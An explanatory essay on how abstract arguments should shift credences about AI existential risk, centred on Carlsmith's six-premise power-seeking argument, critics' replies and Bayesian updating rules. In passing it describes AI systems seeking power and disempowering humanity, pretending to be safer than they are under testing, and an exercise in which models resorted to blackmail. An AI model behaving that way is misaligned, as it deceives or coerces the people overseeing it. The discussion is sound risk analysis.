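# How far abstract arguments, rather than evidence, should move beliefs about AI risk

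## Carlsmith's six-premise argument and how far it moved its readers

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or otherwise destroy most of humanity's long-term prospects. One leading worry is power-seeking, in which systems whose aims conflict with what people want gain control over people or resources in ways their makers did not intend. Philosophers and computer scientists built much of the case for this risk from general premises about goals, intelligence and power, before any system existed on which to test it. How far should such an argument move a person's probability of catastrophe? A reader who finds no mistake in it might become much more worried, or might keep the same estimate until there is something to observe.

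The dispute uses terms from Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly people should believe things and when they should change their minds. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and an update is a change of credence after learning something or thinking something through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents two core rules. The first is that credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1. The second is that a person who receives new evidence should reduce their credence in every possibility it excludes to zero and scale up the rest in proportion. The standard illustration is the solar eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions saw the Sun deflect light as Einstein had predicted. The result surprised physicists, and the more surprising the evidence, the more it should raise credence in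 a theory that implied it.

Most evidence fits one claim better than another without ruling either out. The likelihood ratio measures how much better. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update, a person multiplies their odds by this ratio. Someone with a credence of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. An observation three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false brings those odds to 3 to 9, a credence of 25%.

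### Learning from an argument

An argument supplies no observation, so it has no obvious likelihood ratio. The standard account also assumes, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, that "A Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs." Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, traces this assumption to the first of the two rules. In its full form, that rule requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical truth and to be no more confident in a claim than in anything that follows from it. A reasoner that meets these requirements has already drawn every conclusion its beliefs support, so it would gain nothing from reading a philosophical report.

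People are not like that, and Pettigrew thinks it would be odd to call them irrational for it. His example is a first-year logic student who uses a truth table to find out whether a formula is always true. The student grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out "true", which seems exactly right. To allow for this, Pettigrew builds on a 1967 proposal by the philosopher Ian Hacking and works with the possibilities that a person has not yet ruled out, by looking or by thinking. A finished truth table rules out some of those possibilities, just as seeing an eclipse does, so a limited reasoner can update on an argument.

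A truth table can settle a question of logic, but the premises of an argument about future AI are guesses, so reasoning alone often shows a reader only that her credences are inconsistent. Suppose she gives catastrophe a 1% probability, but her answers multiply to 5% when someone takes her through the argument step by step. She is then more confident in the premises taken together than in the conclusion that follows from them, so she has to change something. She can raise the 1% or lower her credence in one of the premises, and the probability calculus doesn't favour either change.

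### The six premises

Joe Carlsmith took readers through the argument in this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote the report as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, for its "Worldview Investigations" project. He described the report's views as personal and as "rough, unstable" when he announced it in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

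Carlsmith starts from the thought that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire. He finds the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but don't control the fate of mice, and they didn't steer human evolution, whereas people will shape the systems they build. His argument relies mainly on the hypothesis that an agent that plans and understands its situation will by default have an incentive to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. Such a system would actively try to spread, unlike nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up.

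Carlsmith then states six premises about what will be true by 2070 and gives each a credence, assuming the earlier ones hold.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (research, strategy, persuasion), that make and execute plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. **65%**
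2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. **80%**
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. **40%**
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage. **65%**
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. **40%**
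6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. **95%**

Multiplying the six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe by this route.

The third and fifth premises, each at 40%, lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power on any input, especially with machine learning, where developers select systems for measured behaviour without directly controlling their objectives. But a developer only needs good behaviour on the inputs a system will actually meet, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system could pretend to be safer than it is, but he considered that a fairly specific behaviour, which testers would be looking for. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, far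 short of losing everything, and that frightening failures would probably bring recalls, regulation and perhaps international bans. These are judgements of plausibility, based partly on history such as nuclear accidents and human cloning, which another sensible person could weigh differently.

Carlsmith regarded his 5% estimate as uncertain. Low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also had two doubts that he could not attach to any premise. First, the whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he had a background sense that visions of the future of this type generally turn out wrong. Second, the people he discussed AI risk with most were friends and colleagues whom he knew largely because they shared the concern. He tried to allow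 for both doubts in his numbers, "hazily". He would also have made a smaller upward correction, of a percentage point or two, because a catastrophe could still happen with one of the premises false, which makes the product of their probabilities a lower bound.

In May 2022, a year after making the report public, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate of the probability of catastrophe had risen from 5% to above 10%. His 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk" revisits why 5% was too low. A rise from 5% to 10% is small for such an uncertain estimate. It changes the odds from 1:19 to 1:9, so one observation about twice as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would have been enough to justify it.

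### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying six moderate probabilities produces a small one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting a claim into many premises, giving each a plausible-looking probability, and getting a product that is much too low. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. People may fail to imagine having actually learned that the earlier premises came true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Or they may be reluctant to give anything a very high probability, so every added premise lowers the product.

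Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the same criticism in written comments on the report. He argued that someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near one half, so that *n* steps give about 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, close to their geometric mean, and Soares worried that the figure was mostly a product of the format. He thought the later probabilities should climb steeply, because if the first few stages of a story written in advance have already happened, the reasoning that picked them out was probably at least partly right. His cautionary example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into "six stages of doom" before Trump won it.

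Carlsmith had already answered in his report that an argument with very few premises can hide how many separate things have to go a particular way. He gave Soares the example of a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you. Multiplying probabilities is the right method here, and stating the prediction as a single premise would hide how improbable it is. The skill is in splitting an argument into premises where its uncertainties are actually separate. He conceded that he might have treated the fourth and fifth premises as too independent, since a world with a trillion dollars of damage from rogue systems may be well on its way to something worse. But the difficulty of alignment and the timing of advanced AI seemed to him largely unconnected.

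Soares proposed a further test: writing survival, too, as a list of conditions that must all be met. With illustrative credences of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions, and that there is surely some chance of surviving without one of them.

Carlsmith and Soares each estimated the risk using three premises as well as six. Carlsmith's three-premise version, in his appendix, has credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This match is only weak evidence against the fallacy, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. Soares's figures are better evidence. His credences on the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. Quick guesses for all six premises gave him 69%, and he thought the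 truth was higher than either figure. So for someone on guard against the fallacy, doubling the number of premises lowered the estimate by eight percentage points. Most of the gap between 5% and 77% must therefore have another source, and Soares said that a gap that size had to reflect real disagreement about AI and about how people would respond to it.

### Where the reviewers ended up

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and Carlsmith published their comments and credences in *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*. He approached some reviewers because he expected well-developed disagreement, in one direction or the other. Others came through an Oxford research institute or by miscellaneous routes. Mainstream machine-learning researchers were not a priority, so the reviewers are not a sample of expert opinion. Still, they all read the same text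 carefully, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%. Of twelve estimates, six were 2% or below and five were 9% or above.

Soares gave the highest figure. He thought alignment only had to be too difficult to finish in the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless deployment, not extraordinarily difficult. He also did not expect a helpful warning. He thought an AI failure was unlikely to do a trillion dollars of damage without killing everyone, and he doubted that people would learn from one that did. His example was COVID-19, a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics that he expected to change research on dangerous pathogens very little. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and provoked a large reaction.

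The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad. He was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 (75%), but he gave 0.1% to the premise about alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. Those two numbers account for nearly all of the gap. He did not think the report had supplied the positive argument he wanted for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with a wide variety of goals will tend to seek power. His later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the mathematical results cited for this claim do not establish the version the argument needs. Moving a reader from his estimate to Soares's would take an observation about 17 million times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

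The others disagreed about almost everything. The philosopher David Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose overall estimate was 0.5%, thought that competition and correction would usually keep misaligned systems in check, and that if they did not, the systems' values might be only subtly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Ben Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%. In a comment on the collection, he said he was surprised the figure was so small, since he would have guessed a couple of percent, and that the long chain of premises might have biased him downwards.

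The reviewers still disagreed after reading the argument closely. The published table doesn't record what they believed beforehand, so it can't be used to measure how far the argument moved them.

### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, review Carlsmith's argument. Twenty-one of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, completed nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers, with an added question about the multiple-stage fallacy. They worked alone at first, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in, and reopened the forecasts for a last round in May 2023. The final figures are medians of everyone's latest answers.

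| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 75% | 77% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Human disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 13.5% | 5% |
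| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.00002% | 44% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters gave the first three premises together a 42% probability, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They were more skeptical than he was about what happens after people build such systems. The largest disagreement was over whether serious failures would grow into a permanent loss of control, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%.

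Their overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their median credences in the premises. This may be the bias Soares described, but the product of several medians need not match anyone's actual view. In the first round, the median overall estimate was 0.3%, lower than the 0.9% that the medians multiplied to. Individual answers are better evidence. One forecaster's six credences multiply to about 0.007%, but the same person gave an overall estimate of 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, compared with an overall estimate of 15%. At least some people who are good at forecasting either did not believe their own chains of premises or had other routes to catastrophe in mind.

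Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters. He had read their written arguments, and few persuaded him. He was also unsure how far to defer to forecasts given without arguments on questions decades away, where superforecasters have less of a record. He was even less inclined to defer on the sixth premise, because whether a world run by AI systems would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. And he had already allowed for the many thoughtful people who rate the risk lower than he does in his 5% estimate.

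Carlsmith accepted that their lower estimates should make him less confident in his view, since higher ones would have made him more confident. The size of the change depended on what he had expected. He had made no forecast in advance, but he thought he would have bet on the lower estimates, and a result he already expected could change his view only a little.

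## The case for letting arguments move beliefs before the evidence arrives

A year after raising his estimate, Carlsmith argued in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that he should have been more worried from the start. He says people should be as worried now as they expect to be when they can see advanced AI up close. He wrote the paper shortly after the release of the language model GPT-4, when he had noticed that many people who had dismissed AI risk became much more worried once a new model impressed them. That reaction makes sense for anyone who didn't expect AI to get so good so soon, but less sense for someone who did, because they have only seen what they expected.

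The essay is aimed at people who give the arguments some weight and expect AI to keep improving, but are putting off most of their worry until AI improves. It does not defend the six premises again.

### Head and gut

Carlsmith had been such a person. When he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. He later came to take the arguments seriously, but they still felt abstract. He could picture charred cities for nuclear war and hazmat suits for pandemics, but AI made him think of nanobots, which he wasn't good at imagining. He once asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where he worked for a time, how to picture AI killing everyone, and was told "whirling knives."

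He describes this as a convinced head and an unconvinced gut. At the time, he saw the mismatch as a reason for doubt, since a gut feeling can reflect something that explicit reasoning has missed. He now gives it less weight, partly because of cases like a terminal diagnosis. Everyone knows that they will die, yet a patient who looks at the scans and hears an estimate in months can feel that they are learning it for the first time. The patient has learned only when and how they will die. Their earlier failure to feel mortal was not much evidence that they would live forever, and they could have drawn the lessons about how to spend their time years earlier.

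He had smaller examples from AI. In April 2023 he opened a paper about 25 AI characters who organised a Valentine's Day party in an environment like the computer game *The Sims*, and he felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he had not doubted it. If someone had asked him the year before, he would have said that such a paper was very likely.

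### The expected-credence rule

Carlsmith turns this into an argument about probabilities using the expected-credence rule, under which today's credence must equal the average of the credences one might hold later, weighted by their probability. The rule is compatible with predicting the direction of one's next update, though people often think it isn't. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won yesterday's election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise. It will either rise by one point or fall by ninety-nine, and the weighted average of the resulting credences is still 99%.

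His main example is about GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023. Suppose a person is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to them. If it is, they will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence today should then be:

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

With no such model in front of them, the same person may imagine the alarming case too faintly. They guess that they would be at 20% if GPT-6 were scary smart and at 10% otherwise, which gives:

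0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 10% = 18%

Their forecast about GPT-6 is the same in both calculations. The only difference is how well they have predicted their own reaction.

This person will accept a losing bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and assume the winnings can be collected. The person agrees today to sell the ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. They expect to value it at $20 in that case, so the deal looks like a gain of $10. But if GPT-6 is scary smart, their credence jumps to 50%, and they have to sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50. A buyer who knew in advance how the person would react, even one who knew nothing about AI, could go one step further than Carlsmith does and offer to sell the ticket back for $45. The person should accept, since they value it at $50, and they have then lost $15 whether or not a catastrophe happens. If GPT-6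 disappoints, the deal lapses and no money changes hands.

### How much room a low estimate leaves

The rule also limits the probability a person can give to a large rise in their credence. Let *p* be today's credence and *q* the probability that it later reaches at least *x* times *p*. Credences can't go below zero, so this possibility adds at least *q* × *xp* to the average future credence. That average has to equal *p*, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. A person should give at most a 50% chance to their credence ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance to it growing tenfold.

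Someone whose credence is Thorstad's 0.00002%, or one in five million, should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever meeting evidence that raises it to 0.2%, and at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of meeting evidence that raises it to 1%. Suppose they try GPT-6 and come to think 1% is about right. If the model's abilities changed their mind, they should have given abilities like those at most a 1 in 50,000 chance beforehand. If they had instead thought such abilities more likely than not, seeing them should leave their credence below 0.00004%.

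By the time of the essay, Thorstad thought even his own number was too generous. He also doubted that estimating AI risk currently makes methodological sense, and Carlsmith suspects that this is the bigger crux. It probably is, since a limit on how credences move hardly applies to someone who doesn't think he has a meaningful credence.

People who are waiting for a particular signal can have inconsistent estimates. Suppose someone puts the risk below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument, and says that such a paper would take them above 1%. If they think there is a 10% chance of one appearing in the next few years, that possibility alone brings the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. Their current estimate should match that average, but it is lower. The same rule limits pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% certain of catastrophe should give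 at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

Carlsmith found that his own 5% failed this kind of check. He had given a 65% probability to the relevant systems being developed by 2070, and 5% divided by 65% is about 8%. This implied that in a world with such systems he would be, on average, about 92% confident that things would be fine. When he imagined facing possibly billions of machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he didn't expect to feel that confident. By the 1/*x* limit, he should also have given his estimate no more than an even chance of doubling, and it more than doubled soon afterwards. The doubling alone doesn't prove a mistake, since events with a slightly less than even chance happen often, but he wasn't sure that he had received enough worrying evidence in between to justify it.

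### When worry should rise anyway

Carlsmith thinks that people should usually expect new evidence to move them towards what they already believe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should therefore expect to become less worried over time, as AI progress stalls or safety research succeeds, and should treat steadily growing worry as a warning sign. His earlier 5% estimate implied that the arguments for concern would probably look weaker with time, and he wishes he had questioned harder whether he believed that.

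There are exceptions, and he borrows one from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, which will raise your estimate to 10%. Otherwise you will see the sign, and your estimate will fall to zero. The average is still 8%, but you should expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. A person who thinks that advanced AI will probably arrive, and will probably turn out fine, is in a similar position each year that progress continues.

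The rise is only two percentage points, though. Under Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, becoming certain that the systems were coming would have raised his estimate by a similar amount, from 5% to about 8%. Raising it above 10% required further evidence or a correction to the original figure.

The example also depends on the people in the boat being unable to hear how big the waterfall is until they are nearly on top of it. Some people who worry about AI expect everything to look fine in the same way until a sudden disaster. Carlsmith accepts that some dangers may give little warning, but he objects when people who hold this view also count every alarming result as support for it. In 2018 he overheard someone say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments (ones that don't rely on observation) for comfort. The remark was offhand, but the policy it describes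 violates the expected-credence rule. Suppose your credence in catastrophe is 20%, and you think there is a 30% chance that a safety test will catch an AI system deceiving its developers, which would raise your credence to 40%. For the average to stay at 20%, a clean result has to lower your credence to about 11%.

Reassuring evidence can be weak. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example about sending weapons to Ukraine. It compares a theory that each new weapon carries a 2% risk of provoking a Russian nuclear strike with a theory that it carries no risk. Someone who starts at even odds should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability after three new weapons and no strike. A few years without an AI disaster may be similarly weak evidence of safety, especially against a theory that never predicted an early disaster. But those years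 must be some evidence of safety if a disaster would have been evidence of danger.

Some people worried about AI risk have sharply lowered their estimates of it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Under the 1/*x* limit, he could have thought beforehand that such a fall was more likely than not, because his credence in survival less than doubled. Someone whose estimate is near 50% has far more room to revise it than someone whose estimate is near zero.

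### What the rule leaves open

A skeptic who is at 1% today, and would still be at 1% after seeing a scary-smart GPT-6, satisfies the rule. The person at 18% can satisfy it by moving to 42%, or by deciding that the 50% they foresee would be an overreaction and resolving not to trust it. Similarly, the reader whose answers to the six premises multiplied to more than her overall estimate could revise either the answers or the estimate. Probability theory doesn't determine which to revise in both cases. "I'll worry when I see it" is consistent if you doubt that you will see it, or doubt that it would worry you much, but not if you expect both to see it and to be much more worried when you do.

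The case for 42% therefore depends on the later self being the better judge. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a person with a flying phobia, who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are on the plane, but who should not raise it now. He calls whether to defer to the later self a judgement call, and on AI he generally sides with his later self, who will have a lot more data. He would also defer if his later self looked at advanced AI and found it less frightening than he had feared.

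But in the GPT-6 example, most of the gap between 20% and 50% has to come from seeing up close something the person had only described to themselves, rather than from more data. The 20% was already their credence assuming that GPT-6 is scary smart, so learning that it is adds nothing. They would also discover new details, but if they could foresee those details being alarming on average, they should have counted them already. Seeing something up close can correct a judgement, as it does for the patient, who really is dying, or distort one, as it does for the nervous passenger. We can tell that the passenger's judgement is distorted because crash statistics don't change when someone fastens their seatbelt. Nobody has statistics like that for machines more capable than people. I think the patient's case shows only that feeling calm is poor evidence of safety, not that feeling alarmed is good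 evidence of danger.

Researchers can also make their results vivid on purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the alignment-science team at Anthropic, an AI company, about an exercise in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The team wanted results it could describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". A policymaker who becomes more worried after hearing about the exercise may be correcting for an earlier failure to imagine the risk, or may be reacting to a well-chosen scenario. To tell which, they would have to ask how much more likely blackmail was in that set-up if AI systems are dangerous than if they aren't.

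### Potatoes, moods and "oops"

Carlsmith is wary of applying all this too mechanically. He imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person says one in 10⁵⁰, thinks again, and says one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner points out that the estimate has grown ten-billion-fold, which a good Bayesian should have thought almost impossible. But the person had no worked-out probability and made up both numbers. Carlsmith doesn't think AI risk is as silly a question as this, but the limit is less reliable when probabilities are extreme. This makes it a weaker objection to Thorstad's figure, which is a product of six judgements. Changing his 0.1% for alignment difficulty to 1% would multiply the total by ten, and a person might do that after a few more minutes' thought.

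Carlsmith's level of worry still changed with his mood. He thinks such volatility is fine as long as his current credence equals the average of the credences he expects to have later, and he mentions Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. Regular swings are harder to justify. Someone at 20% should expect at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30%, and someone at 30% should expect at most a 7/8 chance of ever falling back to 20%. The probability of ten swings up and back is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, which is under half a percent. A person who expects to swing like that every month probably shouldn't treat either number as their credence, and an average of the two might be better.

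Carlsmith's last caution is against holding on to an old estimate for the sake of consistency. Someone who once gave Thorstad's number but now finds 20% more reasonable might hesitate to update, because they should have thought the chance of such a large move was less than one in a million. Carlsmith thinks they should "just say oops" and update, as he does about his own 5%. The old number may have been far too low, and it probably never came with worked-out expectations about future estimates. He suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty stop more people from changing their minds than respect for their former probabilities does.

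### His statements since 2023

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, puts the chance that the technology AI companies are building will wipe out humanity's whole future at "significant (read: double-digit)". That is consistent with his 2022 estimate of "above 10%", though the two aren't strictly comparable because the newer one has no 2070 deadline. He also said that an argument had made him more pessimistic. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligence safely, and thinking it through in detail convinced him that it depended on getting lucky or getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem in time.

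The question of the later self came up again when he joined Anthropic, where people, as he understood it, were typically less worried about misalignment than he was. He recognised that colleagues, salary and equity could distort his judgement, but he would not commit in advance to resisting his colleagues' views, because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. The expected-credence rule applies here too. If he expected on average to be less worried after a few years at Anthropic, he should either have been less worried already or have treated the change as a bias, like the passenger's fear.

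In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith argues that companies and governments should in the meantime work on "building the brakes", which means creating the option to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. A skeptic can accept this more easily than moving to 42%, since a person can want that option without expecting a catastrophe. Carlsmith suggests that people who find the risk silly or speculative ask themselves what would change their minds, and what they would then think about slowing down.

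## The case for discounting abstract arguments, and the replies

Carlsmith's advice assumes that readers can tell roughly how good an argument is. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, thinks that people often can't, and that when they can't, they should refuse to let the argument change their beliefs. He explains why in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019.

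When he was young, Alexander read books of pseudohistory, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*. Velikovsky seemed obviously right. Then Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously right that he couldn't believe he had been fooled, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which persuaded him again. This went on for several rounds, until he read other cranks, some almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, whose theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to believe the archaeology professors and ignore further arguments, however good they sounded.

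He gives a Bayesian reason for this. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then being convinced is no evidence for the conclusion (the likelihood ratio is 1), and he should keep his prior, the credence he had before he heard the argument. Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, and then reads a convincing argument for it. With a ratio of 1, she stays at 1%. If she is three times as likely to meet an argument this convincing when the conclusion is true as when it is false, her odds become 3 to 99, or about 3%. A ratio of 10 would raise her probability to about 9%.

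The ratio depends on the reader as well as the argument. The same report might warrant a ratio of 10 for a reader who would have spotted any mistake in it, but only 1 for a reader who finds anything well written convincing.

### Whether the reader can check the reasoning

Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He reserves helplessness for fields where he knows little and deceptive arguments are common, such as ancient history and the more obscure parts of medicine. He is also glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

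Refusing to be moved by disputed arguments becomes excessive deference in a field where a person can check the reasoning. Someone who always refused would have to decide how likely each religion is to be true by counting its followers. A reader who can't judge a theory about the Bronze Age may still be able to follow Carlsmith's six premises and look for one that conflicts with something she knows.

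Careful checking doesn't guarantee agreement, since Carlsmith's reviewers did it and still ended up very far apart. But most of them could point to the premise they doubted, which gave them something to argue about and perhaps later to test. A reader who wants to know how far to trust herself could do as Alexander did and read the best cases for incompatible conclusions. If the case for near-certain catastrophe and the case for near-certain safety both seem unanswerable, her feeling of being convinced is weak evidence on this subject.

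Sticking with a prior also requires having one. Alexander could take his from the professors' consensus, but Carlsmith's reviewers had no such consensus to use. In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) compares the belief that superintelligent AI will soon transform the world to religious predictions of an approaching apocalypse. Those predictions have a terrible record, which suggests starting with a low prior. But the comparison is also an argument that the reader has to judge. She might think that AI risk has more in common with physicists' warnings about nuclear weapons, some of which came before anyone had built one.

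### Arguments that people went looking for

A convincing argument is weaker evidence when many people have tried to produce one, even if its wording is exactly the same. Suppose an attempt to build a convincing case succeeds 30% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. If one person tries and succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 6, and a reader who gave the claim a 1% chance should raise that to about 6%. Now suppose twenty people try independently, and she hears about it if any of them succeeds. At least one will almost certainly succeed if the claim is true, but the chance is also 64% if it is false (1 − 0.95²⁰). The ratio drops to about 1.6, and she should move only to about 1.5%.

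Skeptics suspect that something like this has happened with AI risk. A small, clever community has spent years developing arguments for high risk and passing on the most persuasive ones. People who find the idea silly mostly work on something else, so few of them put the same effort into the opposing case. A professional defender of almost any doctrine can out-argue someone who has thought about it for only an afternoon.

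This is a good reason to discount one side's success in debates, but it doesn't make any of the six premises false. Biologists also have ready answers to every common creationist objection, and they are right about evolution.

Long chains of reasoning are also less reliable when their concepts are imprecise. Many early arguments about AI were about a hypothetical system that perfectly maximises a single goal, and it isn't obvious which parts of them apply to a language model. Words like "goal", "planning" and "power" can change meaning slightly between a premise about current systems and one about much more capable systems. If each of six steps independently has a 10% chance of failing for this reason, the probability that none fails is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, even if all the premises are true. A reader who has already lowered her credence in each premise to allow for vagueness shouldn't discount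 for it again.

### Averaging over whether the argument is sound

Distrust still has to become a number somehow. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

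P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

"Probing the Improbable" is mainly about reassuring calculations, such as those on whether particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. "Probing the Improbable" cites a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

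The formula works for alarming arguments too. Suppose that an argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe, and that a reader gives it a 20% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 0.5%. Her credence should be:

0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 10.4%

She thinks the argument is probably wrong, yet it accounts for nearly all of her estimate. Different choices for the two uncertain inputs give very different answers:

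| Trust in the argument | Risk if it is unsound: 0.5% | Risk if it is unsound: 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 25.3% | 30.0% |

Two people can therefore agree on 10.4% for very different reasons. One may think the argument has a fair chance of being sound and see little other danger, while the other thinks the argument is nearly worthless but expects powerful AI to be dangerous anyway. The fallback number is hard to choose because a slightly different version of an unsound argument can be right.

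The 20% also needs defending, even though it sounds modest. Suppose the reader began with a 1% credence in catastrophe. With the same 50% and 0.5%, her initial credence that the argument is sound was also only about 1%. To raise that to 20%, she would have to think a sound argument is about 25 times as likely as an unsound one to hold up this well when she reads it. With Alexander's ratio of 1, she would still be at 1%. If she finds 20% reasonable but doesn't think she is that good a judge of arguments, she should ask where the 1% and the 20% came from.

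Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately for errors. Carlsmith's calculation is a single multiplication, so nearly all the doubt is about the theory that capable agents tend to seek power and the six-premise model of how that would lead to catastrophe. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that everything supporting the estimate is flawed. A second argument helps much less if both rely on the same assumption about the goals AI systems will have.

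### Lower estimates or less certain ones

Skeptics often treat distrust of arguments as a reason for a low estimate of AI risk. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that doubt could push a probability either way, and reply that it raises an extremely low estimate and lowers an extremely high one. Someone whose estimate is 95% because of a chain of reasoning should lower it. An estimate as low as Thorstad's 0.00002% should go up if it rests on reasoning that might be flawed. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, the estimate becomes about 0.05%, which is 2,500 times higher.

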